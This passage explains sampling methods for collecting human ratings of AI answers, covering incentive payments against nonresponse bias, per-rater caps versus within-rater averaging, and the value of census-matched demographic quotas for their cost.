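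Extra pay reduces the bias only if it brings in more of the people who are underrepresented. In the example of women over 55, a bonus that tripled light internet users' chance of taking part, but didn't change heavy users' chance, would reduce the error from 12 points to 7.5. Paying everyone more might do nothing, as Pew found when it varied the reward on MTurk. A crowdsourcing platform has trouble targeting a bonus because it can't tell who decided against signing up, whereas researchers who start from a list of addresses or phone numbers can see who hasn't responded. The telephone survey that MacInnis and Krosnick studied paid $10 to reluctant people on mobile phones and was among the most accurate. But they didn't compare it with a version without the payment, so the $10 may have made no difference.

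Limits on each rater's influence are easier to apply. In the earlier example of ten raters, two of whom made 80% of the comparisons, capping everyone at 25 would weight the raters equally but discard 750 of the 1,000 comparisons. Averaging within each rater first, as Sana and colleagues did for their panels, also weights raters equally and keeps all the comparisons. Neither approach helps if all ten raters differ from the public in the same way.

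Cost is a weak reason for a small study to skip demographic quotas. Tang's census-matched sample cost $3.48 per person, compared with $2.00 for the sample balanced only on gender, and took about two days longer to fill. But its answers to those questions were hardly any closer to the public's, despite the extra $1,184. A developer with the same money might learn more by paying members of a random panel to judge some of the same AI answers.
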